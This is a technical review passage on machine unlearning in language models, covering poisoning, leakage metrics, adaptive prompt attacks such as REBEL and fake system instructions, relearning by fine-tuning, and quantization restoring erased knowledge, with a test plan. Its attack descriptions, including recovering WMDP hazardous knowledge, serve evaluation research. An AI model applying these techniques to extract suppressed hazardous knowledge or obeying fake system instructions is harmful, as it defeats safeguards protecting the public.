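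Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why unlearning fails to remove the effects of poisoned data. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary ones, so reversing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to any change that clean examples produce. If poison has pushed the weights north and clean data can only push them east or west, further training on clean data won't move them back south. The team tested both explanations only on linear and logistic regression, so they remain hypotheses for full networks. The second explanation suggests that a method has to use the poisoned examples themselves, but gradient ascent uses them and still failed on GPT-2.

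The eight methods did not include NPO or REM, and Schoepf and colleagues did not try REM against targeted or Gaussian poison. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the poison entered it during fine-tuning, so these results say little about poison in the initial training of a current model. They do show that a company shouldn't assume a complete forget set is enough. (Some attackers design poison that takes effect only when a company carries out a deletion request.)

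### Deleting enough to forget a whole category

A company may want a model to forget a whole category of data, such as spam. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, the subject of another MUGen talk, ask which examples it should delete before retraining, and how few deletions would be enough. Let p₁ be the distribution to forget, p₂ the one to keep, and p the distribution of the edited data. They require

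KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

so the edited data must be far from the unwanted distribution and close to the other. They prove that the best predictor trained on the edited data then has a loss on p₁ at least α − δ₁ above the minimum possible, and a loss on p₂ at most ε − δ₂ above it. Here δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far p₁ and p₂ differ from p in their inputs alone, ignoring the labels. This weakens the first guarantee considerably. If the unwanted data differ only in their inputs, δ₁ can be as large as α, and the guaranteed extra loss is zero.

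For two bell curves of equal width, with K = KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), the smallest possible damage for a given amount of forgetting is

ε = (√α − √K)², for α ≥ K

If K = 2, the company can reach α = 2 with ε = 0 by making the edited data match p₂ exactly. Reaching α = 4.5 requires ε to be at least 0.5.

Selective deletion starts with the unwanted examples that are least like the retained data. When the two distributions are similar, and ignoring constants, selective deletion can leave a fraction √x of the unwanted data where random deletion would have to cut it to x. For example, it could leave about 32% of the unwanted examples instead of 10%. In the experiments, halving a classifier's accuracy on cats required deleting 50% of the cat pictures selectively or 80% at random. Halving the share of spam that a filter caught required deleting 75% selectively or 90% at random, and for profane comments the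 figures were 85% and 100%. The largest reduction in deletions, 72%, was on artificial data.

Allouah and colleagues used small text and image classifiers, not generative models. In their tests, a model that forgets profanity fails to recognise it, but a chatbot's operator would want the model to recognise profanity without producing it. The approach also deliberately leaves some unwanted examples in the data, so it doesn't suit Orlovec, who wants all of hers removed. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) generalises the definition using hypothesis tests and proves a more robust form of the guarantee.

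### Diagnosing a failure

The last column shows which kinds of model the evidence comes from.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model still gives the forgotten answers, but its other answers are fine | The retain set supports those answers, so there was little memorisation to undo | If the aim is to remove data, check whether a retrained model would answer the same way; if it is to hide the fact, deal with the supporting facts too | Image classifiers |
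| The method works on part of the forget set and forgets too much or too little elsewhere | The set mixes strongly and weakly memorised examples | Sort the examples by the model's confidence and unlearn them in separate parts | Image classifiers |
| Answers on neighbouring subjects get worse | The forget and retain sets share representations | Test neighbouring subjects separately, and avoid training on wrong labels | Image classifiers; small language models for the cause |
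| The fault disappears, then returns during repair | Undiscovered examples share a pattern with the known ones | Look for more of them before repairing again, or try REM | Image classifiers |
| General accuracy collapses while removing scattered errors | The method assumes that the fault sits in a few weights | Switch to a method that doesn't rely on this | Image classifiers |
| The fault persists although the forget set is complete | Training on clean data doesn't reverse the change that the poison made | Test for that kind of poison directly, and retrain without it if the fault remains | Image classifiers and GPT-2 |
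| A retrained model still recognises the unwanted category | The remaining examples are enough to learn it from | Delete more, starting with those least like the retained data | Small text and image classifiers |

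## Testing an unlearned model with questions

Most tests of an unlearned language model involve asking it about the material it was meant to forget and scoring its replies. The usual scores can miss leaks, and some of the harsher tests may falsely indicate them.

### The standard scores

Maini and colleagues defined the scores that most TOFU results use. The truth ratio compares how likely a model finds wrong and right answers to the same question. They reword the right answer, because training may have made its original wording unusually probable, and write five wrong answers on the same template. For each answer they take the typical probability of a token, P(answer | question)^(1/length), and then calculate

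truth ratio = (average for the wrong answers) / (value for the reworded right answer)

If the tokens of "Orlovec's birthplace is Trieste" have a typical probability of 0.6, and those of the sentences naming other cities average 0.3, the ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the model hardly prefers the right answer.

Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a retain-only model. The test measures the share of each model's ratios at or below any given value, and finds the largest difference between the two shares, D. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.05 as a failure.

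Here are some invented ratios for five questions about Orlovec, the first of which asks for her birthplace.

| | Truth ratios | D from retain-only | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | – | – |
| Original model | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.008 |
| Unlearned model | 0.05, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

The unlearned model has a perfect forget quality, even though its ratio of 0.05 on the first question means that it assigns the tokens of "Trieste" twenty times the probability of those of the wrong answers. The score stays perfect because one leaked fact barely changes the distribution of ratios. The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio belongs to, and it covers only one wording of each answer.

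A high forget quality therefore means that the test detected no difference between the two sets of ratios, but a difference may still exist. The test for forgetting 1% of TOFU uses 40 questions, and a model can pass it with D as high as 12/40, or 0.3.

Forget quality also depends on whether it is computed with the original answers or with rewordings of them. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama model with 8 billion weights forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality, which they report as the base-10 logarithm of a p-value (so zero is best), improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited that one forgotten author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. With the original answers instead of the rewordings, the score was −31.05. Even −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model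 had failed the test anyway. This is a reason not to treat a better score as partial success.

Cho and colleagues propose a score called FADE, which needs no fixed answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retain-only model, then compare the probabilities the two models assign to them. In theory, the score estimates the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retain-only model than it had been before unlearning.

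Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers. These are the probability, word overlap and truth ratio on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A harmonic mean stays low if any one number is low. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the utility is 0.48.

PrivLeak is the MUSE score for traces of the forgotten text. It uses membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a text. Zero is best, and a score far from zero in either direction means the model predicts the text either too well or suspiciously badly.

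To test the scores themselves, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the material to be forgotten and 30 on similar material without it, then checked how well each score separated the two groups. If you pick one model from each group at random, the one trained on the material has the higher word overlap with the right answers (measured by ROUGE) 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reply can share many words with the right answer without containing the fact. Maini and colleagues found that the average overlap was already 0.36 for Llama-2-7B and 0.44 for Phi-1.5 before they were trained on any of the TOFU authors.

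*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar check on 13 scores for models that accept both images and text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test best identified which models had the knowledge, but it was less robust than the truth ratio when the researchers later altered the models.

### High scores and high leakage

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared the standard scores with the results of deliberate attacks. Microsoft publicised the study in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026).

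They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six methods. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the weights, while SPUL and ICUL work through the prompt. To attack the first four, a second language model wrote adversarial prompts and revised the ones that failed. The prompts were of eight kinds:

- role-play;
- claims of authority;
- fake system instructions;
- direct requests;
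- hypothetical settings;
- multiple choice;
- requests for structured reasoning;
- texts for the model to complete.

A third model, which the team had trained on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the results for forgetting two authors, or 1% of the data.

| | Forget quality | Utility | PrivLeak | Attack success rate, average |
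|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 29.4 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 4.3 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | −5.4 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | −29.9 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.228 | −22.9 | not attacked |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.445 | −25.4 | not attacked |

The attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against the "unprotected base model". The paper does not define this term, but it presumably means the model trained on all the authors, before unlearning. If so, unlearning protected the model against very few of the attacks. Claims of authority and fake system instructions worked 82.5 to 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions worked least often, at 45 to 50% for three of the unlearning methods and 70% for RMU.

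The team left out SPUL and ICUL because their forget quality fell as the forget set grew, to about 0.001 and 0.006 when forgetting 10% of the authors. This drop may have more to do with the test than the methods, because a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on D. SPUL's score of 0.266 with 40 questions corresponds to a D of about 0.23, while its score of 0.001 with 400 questions corresponds to about 0.14. By D, SPUL had moved closer to the retain-only model, and the larger test was better at detecting the remaining difference.

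Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any tricks. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and 5% in Spanish, but zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

This is weak evidence that translation is harmless. A reply to these questions counted as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3, and the paper does not mention translating replies before scoring them. A correct answer in Arabic script would share almost no words with an English reference, while names and book titles often look the same in German or Spanish. The 2.95% also cannot be compared directly with the 72.8 to 84.3%, because they come from different scoring methods. The study does not include plain English questions scored by the same judge, which would be a better comparison.

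### The missing control

The study covers one small model and 40 questions about two invented people. For a single kind of prompt, a 75% success rate on 40 questions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even before accounting for how similar the questions are.

The judge is a more serious problem. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. In one disputed case, the model had answered that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The father was actually a florist and the mother a game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739. It gave only 0.412 to a reply that repeated a correct answer word for word after a short preamble, and 0.190 to another that plainly revealed the fact. No threshold can sort these three replies correctly, because the wrong one scored highest.

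The judge's scores also follow word overlap closely, with a correlation of 0.924 across all 1,280 replies. Maini and colleagues found that models never trained on data about the authors average 0.36 or more on overlap, so many of these models' replies might well pass a threshold of 0.2.

Gupta and colleagues could have tested this by running the same attack on a retain-only model, which is already needed to calculate forget quality, but they did not. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the 72.8 to 84.3% comes from remaining knowledge and how much from lucky guesses and lenient scoring. A retain-only score of 5% would mean that nearly all of it was leakage, while a score of 70% would mean that NPO had worked almost perfectly.

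The answers to some of the questions are easy to guess. In the paper's main example of recovery, a SimNPO model correctly gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname. Another question is about his gender.

Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. A model treated with NPO reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's writing had been shaped by his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology. The prompt contained no clues to these details. So the study shows that models with a high forget quality can still reveal forgotten text, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of how often this happens.

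### Searching for a prompt that works

The study's attacks follow *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). REBEL begins with an ordinary question. A language model writes many variations of it, a judge scores the unlearned model's replies, and the best variations become the starting point for the next round. REBEL uses up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts for each question. The attacker only needs to be able to query the unlearned model.

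Rybak and colleagues used a smaller Llama model, with 1 billion weights, and a harder task, forgetting 10% of the authors. Their judge was also stricter, as it required the exact fact or a close paraphrase and usually rejected replies that scored around 0.8. The next table compares their success rates with those of Gupta and colleagues.

| | Plain question | 1,000 sampled replies | REBEL | Gupta and colleagues |
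|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 1.50% | 13.25% | 30.00% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% | 84.3% |

The first three columns use the same judge, so the increase from 2% to 60% for SimNPO is more informative than anything in the last column. A company that asked each question only once would badly underestimate what a determined user could get out of the model. RMU was the most resistant of the four methods in one study and the least resistant in the other, so neither study is a good basis for ranking them.

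Rybak and colleagues also found that the usual forgetting scores did not predict how well an attack would work. On WMDP, models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO answered the biology questions with nearly the same accuracy, but the REBEL attack succeeded on 60% of questions against the NPO model and 33% against the SimNPO model. On TOFU, the SimNPO model was more vulnerable.

REBEL has no retain-only control either, and a control matters even more here because REBEL makes so many attempts. Suppose a retain-only model would answer "Trieste" 1% of the time. In 1,000 samples, the chance that it would give that answer at least once is above 99.99%. If the aim was only to remove Orlovec's data, it would be a mistake to count that answer as a failed removal.

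The model that writes the prompts also has access to the right answer. Rybak and colleagues instructed it not to include the answer, but one of the prompts they printed names the city that the target model was supposed to have forgotten. The target had already named the city in reply to the plain question, so the slip did no harm in this case, but it shows that someone needs to screen the prompts.

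On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, REBEL reached 93% against one unlearning method, compared with 32% for plain questions. On these questions, the attacker can keep rewording until the model ranks the correct letter highest, and one of the printed rewordings asks about a different biological property from the original. Repeated rewording might draw out hidden knowledge, or it might just change the guess of a model that doesn't know the answer.

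### Step-by-step questions and visible reasoning

An attacker can also approach the fact in stages. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025), a helper model that still knows the answer explains it step by step, and a program turns each step into a question for the unlearned model. To find out where Harry Potter went to school, for instance, the attacker might ask about his lessons, his friends and his dormitory. (This is different from deducing a forgotten fact from others that the model was allowed to keep, although in practice the two overlap.)

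The paper's numbers are hard to use. Its abstract reports that 62.5% of the prompts recovered facts from a Llama model treated with WHP, but a table gives 62.5% as the rate for direct questions after a different method, Opt-Out, whose overall rate was 43%. Some questions contain the word "Hogwarts", which the model was meant to forget. Sinha and colleagues also count RMU as failing every time, although their example of its output is a long list of frogs and birds, which is a serious fault in a chatbot but contains no information about Hogwarts.

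The transcripts are more useful than the percentages. In one, a model treated with Opt-Out was asked for the name of Harry Potter's school and revealed it while declining to answer, saying it had no information about his school "or his Hogwarts house".

The same thing can happen on a larger scale in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write that Orlovec was born in Trieste, note that it should not reveal this, and then tell the user that it doesn't know. A test that scores only the final answer would count this as a success. If the company displays the reasoning or returns it to developers, the fact has leaked. Even if the company hides the reasoning, it is evidence that the fact was suppressed rather than removed. Unlearning can easily produce such a model when the forget set consists of questions and short answers, because the training then doesn't directly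 target the reasoning in between.

However, the reasoning doesn't always show that unlearning failed, because the model may have worked out "Trieste" from the essay on the city's cafés. Gupta and colleagues' requests for structured reasoning succeeded 60 to 82.5% of the time, no more often than most of their other prompts. But the model they tested does not produce separate reasoning by default.

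### Multiple choice and free answers

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct and compared the model's multiple-choice answers to the WMDP biology questions with its free-form answers. The paper scored each free-form answer by how far it agreed with the original model's correct answer.

Multiple-choice and free-answer tests could give very different results. Models treated with NPO and RMU had about the same multiple-choice accuracy, but their free answers differed considerably in how much they revealed. In one example, both models chose a wrong letter, which counts as successful forgetting on WMDP. Both wrote nonsense when they had to write an answer.

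Multiple choice also hid damage to other abilities. NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability such as MMLU, but NPO did much worse on tests that require written answers, including following instructions and solving arithmetic problems. This damage may explain why NPO and similar methods resisted adversarial prompts better than RMU, since a model that can no longer write properly on a subject has trouble revealing anything about it.

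Methods that train a model to refuse look ineffective on multiple-choice tests, presumably because a model that has learned to write "I don't know" can still give the correct letter the highest probability. Some of these methods do well when the model has to write its own answer. Among them, DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer, revealed the least forgotten information and kept the model's general abilities close to the original's.

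Which result matters depends on who might misuse the model. A company that offers only a chatbot should care most about written answers. If outsiders can see token probabilities, a correct ranking of the answer letters is enough to leak the information.

### Tests that may supply the answer

The attacks so far suggest that ordinary tests overestimate forgetting. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, warn of the opposite error, in which an attack puts information into the model and then appears to have extracted it.

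Their main example is an attack called Enhanced GCG, which searches for a string of 100 tokens to place in front of every question. The search uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to the weights. Earlier research had used it to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Choosing among four answers takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions amount to

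1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

In principle, then, the string has room for all those answers.

A string with room for the answers does not necessarily contain them. The attackers had optimised theirs on fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have stored the answers to more than a thousand others. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted, and used that model and seven of the questions to find a string. When they placed the string in front of questions to the same model without that training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

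The paper concludes that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the string may instead have made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions, which would have brought out biology it already knew. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and that supports the paper's title better than its claim about injection. Either way, a jump in accuracy after such an attack does not prove that unlearning left the knowledge in place.

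Free-form answers add to the doubt about multiple-choice scores. Under the Enhanced GCG attack, an unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time, but only 26.3% of its answers were right when it had to write them itself.

Feng and colleagues found a related problem in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, which is older than the benchmark, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors, and it got better at questions about the others. Since the authors have nothing to do with each other, the model must have picked up general patterns in how GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers. A retain-only model can learn those patterns from the 180 or more authors it is allowed to keep, which is one more reason to attack it too. (Tests that fine-tune the unlearned model are even more exposed to this problem.)

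Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing. A test should add as little information to the model as possible (minimal information injection), and it should cover the ways people will actually use the model (downstream task awareness). In practice, they want researchers to state how much information an attack may add and to report leakage separately for each format.

They also recommend the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If 10 tokens are enough to get a 40-token passage about Orlovec, the ratio is 4. A prompt that short is unlikely to have contained the passage, so most of the passage must have come from the model. A low ratio is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any sentence about it.

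### A minimum test plan

For Orlovec's birthplace, or any similar request, a company could do the following.

1. Before unlearning, write down what counts as a leak, using the list of expected answers. Include partial leaks, such as "a port on the Adriatic".
2. Choose the controls. The original model shows what success looks like for an attacker. If the aim is to remove data, the other control is a retain-only model. A company that can't afford to train one can add invented people to the training data of a smaller model, train a second copy without them, and use the pair to calibrate the test. If the aim is to hide the fact, compare the results with those for a similar novelist whose birthplace was never in the data.
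3. Report forget quality together with D and the number of questions, and report the separate parts of the utility score. Look at the worst individual facts as well as the averages.
4. Ask each question in several wordings and languages, both as multiple choice and with a free answer, and sample many replies. Score replies in the language in which the model wrote them.
5. Run an adaptive attack with a fixed budget of prompts. Reject any prompt that contains the answer or changes the question, and use the same budget on every control.
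6. Score everything the system produces, including refusals and any reasoning.
7. Have two people check a random sample of a few hundred verdicts without knowing which model wrote the reply. Correct the judge if it often disagrees with them.
8. Report how much more the unlearned model leaks than the control does, with a margin of error. If the model passes and outsiders will be able to change its weights, go on to test it after fine-tuning and quantization.

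## Testing whether forgotten knowledge returns when the weights change

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model further or compress it. A company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning has a similar problem, because it trains copies of the model on examples its customers upload. Most of these people mean no harm and just want a model adapted to their own documents or able to run on a cheaper machine. But their changes may bring back Hanne Orlovec's birthplace if it is still in the weights. A company in either position therefore has to test the model both before and after such changes.

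The simplest test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and measure how much knowledge returns. RMU's creators found that this could bring back hazardous knowledge. But training on "Orlovec was born in Trieste" would teach the fact to any model, even one never trained on text about her. The test therefore shows how easily someone with the data can restore the answer, but not whether the answer was still in the model.

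### Training on some forgotten facts and testing the others

If a model is retrained on the same facts used to test it, it may learn them again, so a correct answer doesn't show that they had remained in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by never retraining the model on the facts they tested.

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that nobody could realistically guess one from the others and the rest of the training data.
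2. Divide them at random into two parts, T and V.
3. Make the model unlearn both parts.
4. Retrain it on T.
5. Test it on V.

Suppose the company removes the birthplaces of 100 unrelated novelists, retrains the model on 80 of them, and then asks about the other 20, including Orlovec. Nothing in the 80 indicates that she was born in Trieste. If the model now does well on the 20, the information must have stayed in its weights after the removal. Retraining can expose it because a method that only suppresses answers probably suppresses all 100 in much the same way, so undoing the suppression for 80 tends to undo it for the rest.

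Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the right answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so accuracy on V serves as a substitute.

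Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. Three of their sets of facts came from the model's original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into broad subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping or skill-based questions. The fourth consisted of random birth years for invented people, which they first had to teach the model. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

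recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same training)

For the facts from original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

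The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses, though guessing alone can't produce a rate near 88%. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%.

For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods' rates fell below 35%, so those methods may have removed most of what fine-tuning had added. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so a method that succeeds on it could fail on facts from a model's original training.

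The birthdays also allowed a control, in which Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned them and retrained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, and even the small excess over 25% may come partly from reporting the best of several training settings. Deeb and Roger had no such control for facts from original training, so their argument there depends on how hard those facts are to guess. The argument is convincing for dates but less so for MMLU, where practice on one subject might help with another.

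A low score on V is weaker evidence that the facts are gone than a high score is that they remain. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, training on T might leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger tested a milder version of this by building a model that hid some invented birthdays while still answering questions about others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, though nobody knows whether hiding that arises naturally works the same way. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't be divided into two parts so that practising one teaches nothing about the other.

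### Repeating the test in 2025 and 2026

Later studies found a similar weakness in standard methods. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) took models that scored 0% on a forget set and retrained them on a tenth of it. In the worst case, accuracy on the rest rose above 60%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the full procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, with 80% of the facts in T. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that the model answered correctly. The "resistant combination" is the one with the lowest scores after retraining.

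| | Original | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity: RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity: resistant combination | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biology: RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| WMDP biology: resistant combination | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates of events: RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Dates of events: resistant combination | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

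So RMU is about as fragile as it was in 2024, but unlearning methods don't have to be this fragile. The resistant combination, which changes less dominant components of the model's representations, also did less damage. In the cybersecurity test, it lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to 64.7%, while RMU lowered it to 52.8%. The combination's near-chance scores after retraining are encouraging, but they show only that this particular retraining failed to bring the answers back.

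Xiao and colleagues also report the rise in accuracy from unlearning to retraining, as does *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025). A small rise can be misleading, since a method that forgot nothing would also have a rise of about zero. The accuracy after retraining is harder to misread.

### Is unlearning different from teaching a model to refuse?

Unlearning hazardous knowledge was supposed to protect better than training a model to refuse. Łucki, Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They had full access to the weights of three versions of Zephyr-7B, one treated with RMU, one treated with NPO and one they had trained to refuse hazardous questions. Each scored just under 30% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

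Brief fine-tuning on text unrelated to the hazardous knowledge raised the scores to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for refusal training and 52.7% for NPO. General knowledge hardly changed. Łucki and colleagues concluded that current unlearning largely obscures knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. They also brought RMU's score back to its original level by altering activations while the model ran, without changing any weights.

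The one real difference was that Łucki and colleagues had far less success reading answers from the model's intermediate layers after RMU than after refusal training. RMU had kept the knowledge out of the activations they inspected, but this gave it no advantage once they fine-tuned the model.

Some of the recovered score may come from the format of the test. Łucki and colleagues scored the model on the answer letter it gave the highest probability. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy measured this way returned to about the original level. Accuracy did not recover in the same way when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full wording, particularly for NPO. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. A fine-tuned model that picks the right letter may therefore still be unable to explain the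 answer, and an evaluator who chooses the wrong format may miss knowledge the model still has.

### How rounding the weights restores a fact

Engineers often round each weight to 8 or 4 bits to fit a model on a smaller machine. This rounding, called quantization, can undo unlearning without further training.

Quantization usually divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest step. With N bits, the step size is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 2^(N−1). If that value is 0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.8/8, or 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. At 8 bits the step is 0.8/128, or 0.00625, and the two values round to about 0.519 and 0.538, which preserves nearly all of the change.

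Some changes survive rounding to 4 bits. A weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56, for example, crosses a midpoint and rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. But unlearning usually changes weights very little, because engineers use low learning rates and a retention loss to protect the model's other abilities. Most weights therefore round to the same values as before unlearning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the MUSE benchmark in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). This table shows how closely models continued passages from the Harry Potter books, where a score of 100 would be perfect recitation.

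| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| NPO with a retention loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

Across the methods that tried to protect other abilities, models at full precision retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and the same models rounded to 4 bits retained 83%. Two more complex rounding methods gave similar results on the news articles. Rounding hardly changed the score of the retrained model, which had never seen the books, so the text must have remained in the unlearned models' weights.

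Plain gradient ascent still scored zero at 4 bits, but only because it had wrecked the model. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called SURE. It finds the attention and feed-forward modules with the largest gradients on the forget set, then trains only those at a higher learning rate, so that the changes are larger and more of them survive rounding.

With NPO, SURE cut recitation at 4 bits from 66.0 to zero, while the score on retained text fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient difference, recitation also fell to zero, but the full-precision model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. SURE is also very sensitive to its settings, so it is more useful as evidence for the explanation than as a dependable fix. A company that publishes weights should at least test the model at every precision its users are likely to choose.

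### Ordinary fine-tuning can undo unlearning too

Customers rarely fine-tune a model on data that resembles its forget set, but other data can also restore forgotten knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* found that training on 1,000 general instruction examples restored some of it in most of the models tested. This also happens in image generators, where erased celebrities reappeared after fine-tuning on pictures of other people.

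The BLUR benchmark found that training on text about a related subject restored more forgotten knowledge than training on other text. But BLUR trained for one pass over each dataset, so larger datasets got more training steps. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In one test on Harry Potter, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as text about Harry did.

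They then made a Llama-2-7B model forget ten TOFU authors, retrained it, and asked for those authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The second set consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long retraining on the first set restored none, although that set contained the forgotten names, while a few steps on the second set were enough to restore names.

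Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject. Sentences with the same structure produce similar activations and gradients, so training on one also shifts the model's answers to the others. For Orlovec, training on a customer's questions about where other novelists were born might be riskier than training on an essay about her books. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced the effect, presumably because the forgetting was no longer tied to one kind of sentence.

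### When the damage can be reversed

Successive removals can damage a model so badly that it seems to have forgotten everything. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ask when such damage is permanent. They classify unlearning by whether it also ruins knowledge the model should keep (catastrophic or not) and whether brief retraining restores the original score on the forget set (reversible or not). The goal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

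The main experiments used Yi-6B, which scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After 100 removal requests with gradient ascent, the scores were 9.1% and 6.2%. Retraining on the forget set brought them back to 80.0% and 65.0%. With a learning rate six times higher, both scores fell to zero, not much lower than in the first run, but retraining raised them only to about 2%.

Xu, Yue and colleagues took the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most and measured how far each layer had drifted in the plane of those directions. The average drift was about 12 in the model that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't. A company could use this measure to tell suppressed knowledge from lasting damage before retraining, though the researchers say that nobody can set a universal threshold.

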